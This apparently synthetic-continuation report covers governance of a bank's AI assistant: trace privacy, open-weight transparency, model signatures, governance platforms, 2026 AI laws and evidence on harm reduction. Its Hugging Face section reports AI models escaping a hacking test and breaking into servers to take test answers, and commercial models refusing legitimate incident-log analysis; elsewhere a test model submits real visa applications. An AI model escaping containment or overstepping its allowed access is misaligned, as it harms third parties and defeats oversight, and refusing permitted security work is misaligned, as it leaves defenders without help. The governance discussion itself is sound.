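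The evidence that frequent approvals fail is much stronger than the evidence that any of these designs works. The same Singapore report describes Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt agents more often. If that is right, a low rejection rate alone doesn't show that people have stopped paying attention, and the bank should rely more on the planted requests.

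### Privacy and retention

The traces used for monitoring also contain customers' account details, and sometimes things they would tell only their bank. A tracing system copies this data to storage where many engineers can usually read it.

For live systems with sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing message content separately and putting only a reference to it in the trace. An engineer investigating a slow reply can then see the timings without reading the conversation, while a reviewer with permission can open the text.

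The bank can also remove personal data before it leaves the application. Langfuse's *Masking sensitive LLM data* describes functions that do this to each trace. But masking can hide evidence that a reviewer needs. If every account number is replaced with the same row of asterisks, the reviewer cannot tell whether the assistant revealed another customer's account. The bank could check for leaks before masking, or replace each account number with its own consistent code so that reviewers can still tell accounts apart.

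If a judge model runs on another company's servers, that company receives the conversation, so the bank has to mask sensitive data before sending the conversation or host the judge itself.

Langfuse's *Security FAQ* explains that each project can have its own retention period, after which the software deletes data automatically. A short period reduces the damage from a leak but can destroy evidence. The tribunal ruled on Jake Moffatt's complaint more than a year after he used Air Canada's chatbot. A company that deleted its conversations after 90 days would have had no record of its own to check by then. The bank might keep full conversations for a few months, those involved in a complaint until it is settled, and records of refunds for as long as its compliance rules require.

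Customers may also ask the bank to delete their data. Langfuse's *Managing Personal Data* recommends recording a user ID with each trace so that staff can find all of a customer's traces. The ID won't help them find copies stored elsewhere, such as a failed conversation that somebody pasted into the test set, so the bank should replace the personal details before reusing a conversation as a test.

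## What open-source releases let others inspect

The bank's tests and traces record how its assistant behaves, but not what text the model was trained on or whether the file on the bank's server is the one the developer published. For that information, the bank depends on what the developer has released.

### What a release can contain

An "open" release can include only the model's parameters (the weights) or everything needed to rebuild the model, and each part lets others check something different.

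| Part of the release | What an outsider can do with it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Run any test, train the model further, read its activations | What the model learned from |
| Training code | Check the developer's account of its method | What the code produces, unless the data is also available |
| Training data | Search for personal details, copyrighted text or published test questions | How the data affected the model's behaviour |
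| Description of the data | Read which sources and languages the developer reports | Whether the description is accurate |
| Evaluation results | Compare models, and rerun the tests if the release includes the prompts and code | How the model performs in a particular company's application |
| Licence | Find out which uses and changes the developer permits | Anything about behaviour |

The weights are the most useful part for a deployer. The bank can run its 400 tests on them today and repeat the tests next year on exactly the same model, whereas a developer can change a hosted model in between. If the model does well on a public test of financial questions, the bank could search the training data for those questions to check whether the model had memorised the answers. It could only guess if the developer released just a description of the data, such as "public web pages up to 2024".

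The most thorough check would be to rebuild the model and compare the results, but few deployers could afford it. IBM estimates that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million, including $2 million for the final run of the main training stage.

Most open releases wouldn't permit such a check anyway. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the standard definition of open source. Mozilla also describes an exception outside that group, a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code.

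### Granite 3.3 and Qwen 3

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 companies on how much they disclose about their main models. It is the third and latest edition of the index and has 100 yes-or-no indicators: 34 on the data, computing power and other resources behind the model, 30 on the model itself, and 36 on how people use it and how the company oversees that use. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public documents. Two researchers scored each indicator separately, agreeing 89.4% of the time, and the companies could then contest their scores.

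IBM's Granite 3.3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 both have downloadable weights. IBM scored 95, the highest total in any edition, and Alibaba scored 26. The table shows each company's points on some of the main topics.

| Topic | Points available | Granite 3.3 | Qwen 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| How the company acquired its training data | 12 | 12 | 2 |
| Size, contents and availability of the data | 5 | 5 | 1 |
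| Computing power and energy | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Design and origins of the model | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Capability tests | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Risk tests | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Safety measures added in training | 5 | 4 | 0 |

Alibaba scored zero on those topics because it published too little about them. It may still have tested for risks. The bank could also test either model itself, and its results on investment advice would be more useful than anything IBM has published.

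The documents matter more for questions that testing can't answer, such as where the training data came from. If a regulator asks, a bank that uses Granite can pass on IBM's list of main sources, including the licensed data that no other company in the index disclosed, while one that uses Qwen 3 would have little to pass on. IBM was also the only company to publish risk tests that outsiders can reproduce, and the only one to release its training code.

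IBM's disclosures still have gaps. No company, including IBM, reported how much its training data overlaps with its capability tests, so the bank still couldn't tell whether a good score came from memorization. No company published the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests of its safety measures. IBM's full marks on data also don't mean that anyone can download it, because the access indicator requires only that a third party has it.

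### Scores over three years

The average score was 40.69 out of 100, compared with 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. Much of the 17-point drop since 2024 may come from changes in method rather than a decline in transparency. Wan and colleagues kept only nine indicators unchanged from 2024 and made many of the others stricter. They also added four companies, two of which tied for the lowest score, 14.

Some companies disclosed less, though. AI21 Labs published its model's training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Fewer companies also agreed to submit reports to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025): 30% of those contacted, down from 74% the year before. Microsoft and NVIDIA, both major suppliers of safety tools, were among those that declined.

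The scores partly reflect how much work a company puts into the process. Companies gained almost ten points on average by responding to their draft scores. One company declined, saying this kind of transparency doesn't suit companies that sell to other businesses, but the three highest scorers were all such companies.

Companies that publish weights don't necessarily disclose much else. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while the better-known open developers DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30.

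### Model cards, signatures and bills of materials

A model card is a developer's published description of a model's intended uses, training, test results and known limits. The bank might learn from its model's card that the developer tested the model only in English, which would matter if many customers write in Spanish. Wan and colleagues found that cards and technical reports often omit basic facts such as the model's size. A card is also the developer's own account and describes only the model, so the bank would have to write a separate card for its assistant, covering the system prompt, the two tools and the $40 refund limit.

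A digital signature lets the bank check that a file came from the developer and that nobody has changed it since. The developer's software computes a hash of each model file, a short string that almost certainly changes if even one parameter does. It then signs the hashes with a private key that only the developer holds. The bank recomputes the hashes from its own copy and uses the developer's public key to check them against the signature. If an attacker has replaced the file on the download site, the check fails unless they also stole the private key.

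The bank has good reason to check. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts more than two million AI models for download. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with the public models. With signatures, each deployer could confirm that its own files had not been altered.

A valid signature doesn't show that a model is safe. A developer can sign a model that recommends shares as easily as one that refuses to. Files in some formats can also run hidden code when a program loads them, so the bank should choose a format that prevents this, such as Safetensors, which Hugging Face created.

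A bill of materials lists everything that goes into a system. Companies usually generate one in a standard format such as CycloneDX or SPDX. A simplified list for the bank's assistant might look like this:

```yaml
application: bank-assistant, release 14
components:
- base model: granite-3.3-8b-instruct
  publisher: IBM
  signature: valid, checked 2026-11-30
- adapter: investment-policy-3
  trained on: policy-examples-2026-09
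- guard model: qwen3guard-8b
- scanner: llm-guard
- system prompt: version 41
- documents: fees-2026
- tools: get_transactions, refund_fee
```

When development of LLM Guard stopped in July 2026, a bank with such a list could have searched it and found every affected application in minutes. Staff would also see from the list that replacing the base model means retraining the adapter. The list wouldn't show how the parts behave together, and its accuracy depends on the process that updates it. If a developer adds the `waive_fee` tool without listing it, the list will give no sign that anything is missing.

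NVIDIA applies two of these ideas to agent skills, packages of instructions and code that an agent can load. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reports that NVIDIA signs each skill, scans it for hidden instructions and other risks, and publishes a card describing it. Frank Dickson, an analyst at the research firm IDC, doubted that anyone could fully validate software built from open contributions, though he thought signing might help.

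### What agent products disclose

A company that buys a finished agent usually gets less information than one that downloads a model. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compiles public information on 30 widely used agents, 13 of them built for businesses. It records 45 facts about each as of the end of 2025, including eight about safety, such as guardrails, test results and any outside testing.

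No public information was found for 135 of the 240 safety entries. The missing share was highest for business agents, at 66%, compared with 44% for chat agents. The developers of 25 of the 30 agents had published no internal safety results, and 23 agents had no information about third-party testing. Only four had a safety report on the agent itself rather than its underlying model. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety categories.

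IBM's standing in the two indexes depends heavily on the product. It leads the index of model developers, but Staufer and colleagues found no documented option for stopping its watsonx agents, even though these can run without supervision. HubSpot had hired a firm to try to break into Breeze, another business platform, but published neither the method nor the results.

The researchers didn't test any of the agents, so a blank entry may mean that a safeguard exists but isn't described publicly. Vendors may also show customers documents that they don't publish. When the researchers asked companies to check the entries, only four gave substantive comments. A bank choosing an agent could ask the vendor about each of the eight safety categories and refuse to sign a contract until it gets answers.

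### The Hugging Face incident

SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test of their hacking ability, then used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws to break into Hugging Face's servers and take the test's answers.

Hugging Face staff investigating the attack first sent the logs to commercial AI models, but the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands, The Stack reports. Fortune (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". Hugging Face switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. It used the model to analyse more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, according to NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*.

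This is good evidence that a guardrail can block legitimate security work when a company most needs it. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) goes further, claiming that Hugging Face could deal with the attack only because it had access to open models. But the closed models did some of the work, and a developer could offer verified security teams a less restricted version. Even then, Hugging Face would have had to send its logs to another company during an attack.

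### The Open Secure AI Alliance

NVIDIA and other companies launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026, less than two weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. By 4 August it had more than 120 members, including Microsoft, IBM and Hugging Face, but not Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Its members share open tools for securing agents, and they argue that outsiders should be able to inspect the whole agent, not only its model. That includes the harness, the software that gives a model its context and carries out its actions.

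At the launch, NVIDIA released NOOA (NVIDIA Labs Object-Oriented Agent), a research framework for harnesses. The company says NOOA connects harnesses to models in ways that make an agent's behaviour easier to test, trace and audit. The code is on GitHub for anyone to try. The launch announcements include no measurements of how much easier NOOA makes testing, tracing and auditing, or of whether agents built with it behave better.

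The alliance's announcements combine working code with plans, and some of the code is older than the alliance.

| Item | Status | What a bank can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| garak, OpenShell and Microsoft's testing toolkit PyRIT | Released | Test a model or restrict an agent now |
| NOOA | Released as a research framework | Experiment with it |
| asago | Partly built at its August launch | Try the policy mapper and the agent-testing tool |
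| SAFE | Draft open for comments | Comment on the draft |
| Tests, detection rules and policies based on SAFE reports | Possible later products of SAFE | Nothing yet |

SAFE, the Shared AI Findings Exchange, would let organisations report AI security incidents and near misses confidentially. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) compares it to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports of safety problems. SAFE's analysts would look for repeated control failures and recommend improvements.

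Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* describes the draft rules. Members would have to report an AI system that enters another organisation's systems without authorisation or exposes confidential information, whatever the cause. They would notify affected organisations as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential report within four business days. Where appropriate, they would publish the basic facts within 30 days. They would report on repairs within 90 days. They would also have to preserve evidence such as prompts, traces and permissions.

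If the bank joined and its assistant revealed one customer's balance to another, the bank would have to report the leak, but it wouldn't have to report a misquoted fee. If a guardrail caught the instruction hidden in the one-cent payment, the bank might have to report that too, since the draft covers some near misses.

The draft gives companies no legal protection for what they report, whereas US aviation regulators waive some penalties for pilots who promptly report honest mistakes to NASA. A bank's lawyers might reasonably advise it not to write down, within four days, an account that a customer could later use in court. NVIDIA's deputy security chief, Julien Soriano, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback", but companies had only been asked to comment on a draft.

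Existing rules leave gaps that such a scheme could fill. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that, according to state officials, the Hugging Face attack fell below California's threshold for mandatory reporting. The federal government has since begun work on its own process. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a real State Department website (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). A White House task force then said that AI developers must disclose such incidents immediately. The federal process is for developers, while SAFE would also cover deployers such as the bank.

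### For and against open weights

For a deployer, the main advantages of open weights are local hosting and the freedom to adapt the model. Outsiders can also look for faults that the developer missed or didn't mention.

The main objection to releasing weights is that anyone can remove the model's safeguards. This takes little effort, since even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. The developer also can't undo the release, so if the model turns out to help criminals, the developer can only offer a new version and hope that people switch. With a hosted model, the developer could change it for every user at once. The Linux Foundation accepts that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified copies can be hard to trace.

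NVIDIA replies that closed models carry the same risks, because determined attackers will find ways to exploit them. The Hugging Face attack supports this point, since OpenAI's models carried it out. This shows that closed models aren't safe, but publishing weights could still add further risk.

The disagreement is about whether attackers or defenders gain more from a release, and the Hugging Face case doesn't settle it. GLM 5.2 was useful because it would process real attack commands, but it would probably do the same for an attacker. The alliance's announcements contain no measurements of how often people misuse open models or how many attacks these models have helped stop.

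A bank that downloads a publicly available model adds almost nothing to the public risk, but it does take on some risk itself. A modified copy with a familiar name may answer requests that the original would refuse, which is another reason to check the signature and rerun the tests.

### Whether deployers use the access

Many developers choose open models, but there is little evidence that they inspect them. In a worldwide survey by SlashData and Mozilla in May 2026, 79% of developers adding AI to their applications used open models and 71% used closed ones. Of those using open models, 51% ran them in production, compared with 63% for closed models. The gap was wider at large enterprises, where the figures were 57% and 73%.

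Developers in a Mozilla survey chose models mainly for cost and privacy. Privacy is a reason to host a model locally, but developers can choose on either basis without examining how a model was built. In the survey, 18% named the difficulty of evaluating or comparing models as a problem, so at least some try to make those assessments. These figures don't show how many developers check signatures, read training code or search the data.

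A few companies clearly use this access. Hugging Face ran GLM 5.2 on its own machines, and Rakuten's filter for personal data reads the activations of an open-weight model. Uber monitors more than 200,000 sessions a day with a system that reconstructs what its agents did, and it has contributed that system to the alliance. All three are technology companies with large engineering teams, so they aren't typical deployers.

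Deployers can benefit from inspections that others carry out. Cao and colleagues needed downloadable weights to show how fine-tuning weakens refusals, and Erez and colleagues could examine garak's detectors because the code is public. A bank can act on both studies without inspecting the weights or code itself. But this helps only with the parts that researchers can access. Staufer and colleagues found that 23 of the 30 agents were entirely closed as products, and that most relied on closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

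## Governance platforms, approvals and audit records

By the time the bank's assistant goes live, its test results are on an engineer's server, its traces are in a monitoring tool, the investment policy is in git, and the manager's approval may be in an email. For each AI system, a governance platform keeps an entry that stores or links to all this evidence and names the person responsible.

### The bank's assistant in a governance platform

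IBM's watsonx.governance and Credo AI's platform both organise their records by use case, meaning the business purpose an AI system serves. A bank might use the same model to answer customers' questions about fees and to assess loan applications. The model might pose little risk in the first use and a lot in the second, so the bank needs a separate entry for each.

The bank has to find its AI systems before it can list them in an inventory. A branch team could set up its own chatbot on a cloud account without telling head office. IBM's *Solution components in Governance console* describes a library called Discovered AI, which holds such unapproved systems until someone brings them under the company's rules. Futurum Research's *The Governance Gap* (2026), a paper that promotes IBM's product, says the company can then assign each system to a documented use case, shut it down, or accept it and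 record the reason. IBM's automated search started with Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds, with more platforms to follow. It might find the branch's chatbot but miss an AI feature that a supplier had added to the bank's payroll software.

The customer assistant has an official sponsor, so its product manager creates the entry. With the fields listed in IBM's *Creating and managing AI use cases*, it could look like this:

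```yaml
name: bank-assistant
inventory: customer-facing AI
description: Answers questions about accounts and fees;
  refunds one overdraft fee per customer per year, up to $40
risk level: High
owner: head of digital service
supporting data: investment policy, test report, bill of materials
status: Ready for use case approval
tags: agent, customer service
```

Only the name and the inventory are required. If the bank wants a description and a risk level for every system, it has to make those fields mandatory itself.

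The next steps are risk classification and approval. TD SYNNEX's *End to end AI lifecycle click through* (2024), a presentation from a company that distributes IBM's software, shows the order. The business team fills in two questionnaires, one on whether the EU AI Act applies and one on the risks of the use case, and a specialist reviews the answers. The platform then copies the relevant risks from IBM's Risk Atlas into the entry and sets a risk rating. Finally, legal, technology and security staff decide whether to approve the use case. The specialist's review is very important because every later step depends on answers from the team that wants the approval.

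The EU questionnaire classifies each use case as prohibited, high risk, limited risk or minimal risk. The assistant would probably count as limited risk, because it talks to customers but makes no decisions about credit. But IBM suggests rating any model that processes sensitive personal data "High", and the assistant reads customers' transactions. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), which compares the EU AI Act with two voluntary standards, recommends recording such ratings separately. Otherwise, a reassuring result on one scale could hide a legal classification on another. The bank would have to repeat the questionnaire if it let the assistant decide on overdraft limits.

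IBM's list of statuses separates approval of the idea from approval of the finished system. "Use case approved" allows developers to start work. After they have built and tested the assistant, someone must change its status to "AI asset approved" before it goes live. IBM advises rejecting a system that misses its performance thresholds. The bank's 400 tests belong at this second stage.

Neither status shows how carefully anyone checked. Users can change the status by hand, and in a 2024 version of its documentation IBM describes an optional approval process as simple as sending someone a link and getting a sign-off by email. The platform offers some separation of duties. Under IBM's standard roles, developers can't edit the reviews of their models, and risk managers and validators can't delete records, though full administrators can.

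Once the assistant is live, the platform needs data on how it behaves. IBM's *Governing AI models in watsonx.governance* describes preset alerts for toxic language, hate speech and profanity, along with measurements of speed and quality. Recommending a fund would trigger none of those alerts, so the bank would have to connect scores from its own judge model. Credo AI relies more on other companies' monitoring tools. Its platform connects to them, checks their results against the limits set at approval and files the data as audit evidence, according to Kadapatti (2025) in *AI Monitoring & Data Integrations With Credo AI*. ServiceNow's competing AI Control Tower also has approval tasks and issue records. *Using AI Control Tower*, from ServiceNow, mentions rules that automatically mark AI systems as "managed", and a buyer should ask what conditions a system must meet to get that label.

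If the assistant's scores fall below its thresholds, IBM's documentation recommends the status "Under revision". It then suggests updating the thresholds if regulations or expectations have changed, and withdrawing the system if it still falls short. Any change to a threshold needs a documented reason, as with the bank's tests. The record should also keep the old threshold and the name of the person who approved the new one.

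In a scheduled review, the bank might check whether the assistant still has the same purpose, model, tools and owner. If the bank replaces the model sooner, it shouldn't wait for the scheduled date to review the assistant. IBM's Governance Graph maps the links between models, agents, tools and use cases, so it can show which applications depend on a model that its developer has withdrawn.

Eventually the bank retires the assistant and marks it "Decommissioned". IBM recommends deleting the model from the workspace after that, which leaves a greyed-out line in the record. The bank must also cancel the assistant's tokens and keep its traces for as long as the bank's retention rules require.

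### Laws and standards in December 2026

Both the EU AI Act and Colorado's AI law changed in 2026, so compliance guides from 2025 give dates that no longer hold.

| Law or standard | Applies from | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, prohibited practices | 2 February 2025, with additions from 2 December 2026 | Banned uses; the additions cover non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material |
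| EU AI Act, transparency | 2 August 2026 | Telling people that they are dealing with AI, and marking generated content |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 | Credit scoring, hiring, education and others |
| EU AI Act, high-risk products (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 | AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | 1 January 2027 | Automated tools that materially influence consequential decisions about consumers |
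| California's automated-decision rules | 1 January 2027 | Automated decisions by businesses under the state's privacy law |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary, published in 2023 | A company's system for managing AI, which an auditor can certify |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 | Voluntary, published in 2023 | Guidance on identifying, measuring and managing AI risks |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, sets the new dates for the high-risk duties. These duties include risk management, technical documentation, automatic logging and human oversight. According to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, the original dates were 2 August 2026 for Annex III and 2 August 2027 for Annex I. Lawmakers postponed the duties partly because the technical standards that companies need for compliance were late.

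The law firm Steptoe points out that the postponement didn't affect the transparency duties, which generally apply from 2 August 2026. Generative systems on the market by then had until 2 December to start marking their output. Deployers must also take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, a duty the July regulation softened.

Systems already in service when the high-risk rules start to apply are covered only if their design later changes significantly. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. If a bank launches a credit-scoring system in November 2027, the bank's duties could depend on whether a 2028 update counts as a significant change, and the system's version records would be the main evidence.

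In the United States, Colorado repealed its 2024 AI Act before it took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) dates the replacement to 14 May 2026 and notes that a legal challenge by the AI developer xAI could delay it. The new law drops annual impact assessments but keeps disclosure and record-keeping duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. A loan decision would probably count as a consequential decision, but a $35 refund is unlikely to.

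Colorado's detailed rules were still in draft in late October. The state's attorney general has promised to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that this promise is not binding and asks for at least twelve months to comply.

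California's rules start on the same day, but Zweifel-Keegan warns in *A view from DC* (2026) that many automated systems may fall outside them because the underlying privacy law covers only certain businesses. More state laws are likely. In June, ABC News reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning not to.

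American banks also follow federal guidance on managing the risks of the models they use. Monitaur, which sells governance software, says the latest version, SR 26-2, leaves out generative and agentic AI. If so, the guidance doesn't cover the bank's assistant, and the bank has to decide for itself how much checking the assistant needs.

ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework have no deadlines. A company might adopt them because a customer's contract requires it, or because it wants one procedure that works across several countries. An ISO certificate means an auditor found a working management system at the company, but it doesn't give the failure rate of any particular chatbot.

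### From a legal duty to a piece of evidence

Governance platforms map each legal duty to a control, a general action that may satisfy several laws at once, and attach evidence to the control. If the bank kept a separate checklist for each law, many of the items would overlap. *The Unified Control Framework* (Eisenberg, Gamboa and Sherman, 2025) sets out the method and controls developed at Credo AI.

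The control library began as more than 100 controls, written for about 50 individual risks. Merging those that overlapped left 41, each covering an average of four risks. When the library was tested against Colorado's 2024 AI law, it had no general control for reporting incidents. Adding one brought the total to 42.

If the bank has customers in the EU, the Act already requires the assistant's provider to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system. The provider is probably the bank itself, since it built the assistant and offers it under its own name. Eisenberg and colleagues mapped a similar duty in Colorado's old law to CONTROL-025, which covers disclosing the use of AI. The bank could use the same control and fill in the details.

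| Step | For the bank's assistant |
|---|---|
| Legal duty | Customers must know that they are dealing with AI |
| Control | CONTROL-025: disclose the use of AI |
| Tasks | Show a notice before the first reply, in every language the app offers; test it before each release |
| Evidence | Approved wording, test results, and the share of live conversations whose trace includes the notice |
| Owner | Head of digital service |

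The three pieces of evidence differ in strength. The approved wording shows only that somebody wrote a notice, and the test results show that it appeared on the day of the test. The traces come closest to showing what customers see, but if an app update hides the notice on older phones, the server will still record sending it. Somebody has to open the app on an old phone to find the fault.

Credo AI's sample guidance for another control, on who and what may access an AI system, has a similar gap. It lists five kinds of evidence for companies to supply: written policies, configuration files, authentication setup logs, audit logs and records of reviews. The guidance mentions over-permissive roles as a common problem, but a company could supply all five while its agent held a token as powerful as the one at PocketOS. The bank should add a sixth, the result of a test that uses the assistant's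 own token to attempt something forbidden, such as refunding another customer's fee.

A map of this kind is most useful when the law changes. *Navigating U.S. State-level AI Regulations* (Gamboa, Fuelle and Eisenberg, 2025) promotes a unified set of controls as a way to keep up with many state laws, and Colorado's repeal is a fair test of the idea. The controls for disclosure and appeals probably carry over to the new law. The control for societal impact assessments was on the Colorado list only because of the requirement that lawmakers dropped, so a company can now decide whether it still wants those assessments for other reasons. Without the map, staff might continue the assessments for years because nobody remembers the original reason for them.

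One free alternative, Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) EU AI Act* (2025), labels how closely each article of the Act matches a control in the framework's library. It dates from July 2025, so a company using it has to add the 2026 amendments.

The weak point of any map is the judgement that a control satisfies a duty. Eisenberg et al. checked their risks and controls mainly through interviews with six or seven colleagues. Two language models drafted the guidance for each control, and one to three people reviewed it. The paper doesn't measure how much any control reduces risk. Nobody had independently assessed whether a company that followed the map would comply with the law, so a bank's lawyers should check and revise it before relying on it.

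### Recording a rule and stopping a system

A rule in the governance platform that refunds over $40 need staff approval has no effect on refunds unless the gateway enforces it. Frontier also distinguishes between a product's reach across a company and its ability to enforce rules. One product may list all of a company's AI systems but control only a few of them, while another may reliably block a tool call without any record of the business rule behind it.

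With IBM's tools, staff define a control in watsonx.governance, which passes it to the software that runs the AI, such as watsonx Orchestrate. That software enforces the control and sends back evidence. IBM has also added guardrails to watsonx.governance itself (IBM, 2024). But the bank's assistant runs in the bank's own app, so the bank would have to connect watsonx.governance to its own gateway.

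| Event | Platform keeps records only | Platform also controls the gateway |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's approval expires | The entry shows an overdue review | The gateway refuses the assistant's tool calls |
| A developer adds the `waive_fee` tool | The entry is out of date | The gateway blocks the tool until someone approves it |
| The owner marks the assistant as decommissioned | The label changes | The gateway cancels the assistant's token |

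A cheaper option is to enforce approvals at release. *UGAF-ITS* (2026) describes GEAP, an earlier system by the same researchers. GEAP turns governance policies into fixed rules at five checkpoints in development and issues signed records of the results. The bank could set up its release software to reject any version of the assistant without the status "AI asset approved". This would stop a team from skipping the approval, but it would not detect or stop misbehavior by an approved agent after release.

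Enforcement also means that clerical errors can cause outages. If the gateway blocks the assistant when its approval expires, and the person who renews approvals is on holiday, every customer loses the service. The bank could allow two weeks' grace for a late review but cut off access immediately when the owner orders a shutdown. It would also have to restrict who can edit the status field, because anyone who can change it to "approved" could put an agent into service.

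Buyers can find out which kind of platform a vendor is selling by asking the vendor to mark a test agent as decommissioned, then checking whether the agent can still use its tools.

### Evidence that the platforms work

Vendors mostly report gains in speed. IBM's page on *watsonx.governance* credits the product with a 150% increase in "operational efficiency" at Infosys, an IT company with more than 2,700 AI use cases. The page doesn't define the term or say how often any of those systems harmed someone. Faster approvals are useful because teams are tempted to avoid a slow process. But approvals also get faster when reviewers stop reading the applications, and the efficiency figure can't show whether that happened.

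Outside reviews compare features more than results. Frontier assessed 23 products in November 2026 using vendors' public documents. When a document is missing, it treats the feature as uncertain rather than absent, and it says its assessment is neither a ranking nor a certification. The research firm Gartner has published its first Magic Quadrant for AI governance platforms, and Monitaur says it was named a "Visionary" in it. A bank can use such reviews to draw up a shortlist, but someone would have to measure how AI systems behave to learn whether a platform makes them safer.

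An auditor could take two useful measurements without waiting for an incident. The first is the share of a company's AI systems listed in its inventory. If an independent search of a bank's networks and contracts found 60 systems, and the bank's inventory listed 45 of them, coverage would be 75%. The second is the share of controls marked complete that work when tested. These measurements would show how far the company can trust its records, but not how much harm the platform prevents.

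Researchers can't find out whether a governance platform made a difference just by asking companies whether they have one and how many AI incidents they had last year. One problem is that a platform helps a company notice incidents. Suppose two banks each have 40 AI failures in a year. The bank with a platform notices 30 of them, and the one without notices 10. The first bank would report three times as many incidents, although both banks' systems failed equally often.

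Other biases can make the platform look more effective than it is. Companies that buy one may also have larger security teams and more cautious managers, either of which could reduce incidents on their own. Some companies buy a platform because they have just had a serious incident, and this timing can also distort the results. Researchers can adjust for company size and industry, but not for differences the survey didn't cover. A company could get better evidence by introducing the platform in randomly chosen departments first and having the same outside reviewers count failures in every department.

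### Whether records replace checks

Critics worry that complete records can give a company false confidence. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) praises Credo AI's published controls but notes that a company can map a control to the right regulation and still leave it "silently unenforced". The problem is real, though the paper has an interest in raising it because it offers its own framework as the remedy. Eisenberg and colleagues themselves write that their approach depends on people to carry out the controls and that independent evaluation remains critical.

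A product manager with a launch date next week might copy the answers from the last project's questionnaire, and a reviewer with thirty more to read might approve them. The dashboard then shows the same green mark as it would after a careful review, and senior managers, who see only the dashboard, may decide that further testing is unnecessary. The bank would have been better off with a blank entry, because managers could have seen that the work was unfinished.

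Defenders of the platforms can reply that nobody can check a system they don't know about. Suppose a bank customer reports on a Saturday night that the bank's AI assistant has revealed someone else's balance. The engineer on duty needs to know which model and tools the assistant uses, whether other applications share them, and who has the authority to switch it off. With a current inventory that names an owner, the engineer can find this out in minutes. The name helps only if that person still works at the bank, can be reached and is allowed to order a shutdown.

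The reply is a good argument for a short, accurate inventory but a much weaker one for long questionnaires, which take time the same staff could spend on testing. A small company with five AI systems could keep its inventory in a spreadsheet and lose very little. The bank, with dozens of systems and several regulators, probably needs a platform.

To check whether its records are still accurate, the bank could pick 20 completed controls at random each quarter and have someone outside the responsible team test them. If three fail, the failure rate among all its controls could plausibly be from about 3% to 38%. That range is too wide to report to a regulator, but the bank would have three specific failures to fix and a good reason to test more.

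## Does harmful behaviour fall in deployed systems?

An audit can confirm that the guardrail on a bank's AI assistant is switched on and blocks the messages it should, but not whether customers get fewer harmful replies as a result. If a customer asks which fund to buy and the guardrail blocks the message, the block prevents bad advice only if the assistant would have given it. The assistant's system prompt might have led it to decline anyway.

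The benefit therefore depends on the model behind the guardrail. Suppose a guardrail catches 95% of violating requests, whether or not the model would have answered them. The guardrail prevents about 69 harmful answers per 100 violating requests if the model would have answered 73% of them, but only about two if the model would have answered 2%.

### Five kinds of evidence

This table ranks the available kinds of evidence by how well they can show that a tool reduced harm, with the strongest at the top.

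| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled field trial | Whether a tool reduces harm to real users | Needs very many users when harm is rare |
| Test of a whole system with and without the tool | How much the tool changes the system's response to given requests | The requests may not resemble real ones |
| Company report from live use | Error rates and delays on real traffic | Usually has no comparison without the tool, and the company decides what to publish |
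| Incident records | That a particular harm happened, and sometimes why | Nobody knows how many incidents went unrecorded |
| Classifier accuracy | How well a check sorts labelled text | Leaves out the model behind the check |

The middle of the ranking is debatable. A company report covers real customers, unlike a test with invented prompts, but without a comparison, readers can't separate the tool's effect from other causes. Incident records can't give a rate, though a single well-documented failure disproves a claim that a control always works.

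Classifier accuracy comes last because it may not carry over even from one assistant to another. She et al. added retrieved documents to the text that guard models judged, and found that how often the guard models changed their verdicts depended on which model wrote the reply. Llama Guard 2 and 4 changed their verdicts least often on replies from a small Gemma model, while one version of gpt-oss changed its verdicts most often on that model's replies.

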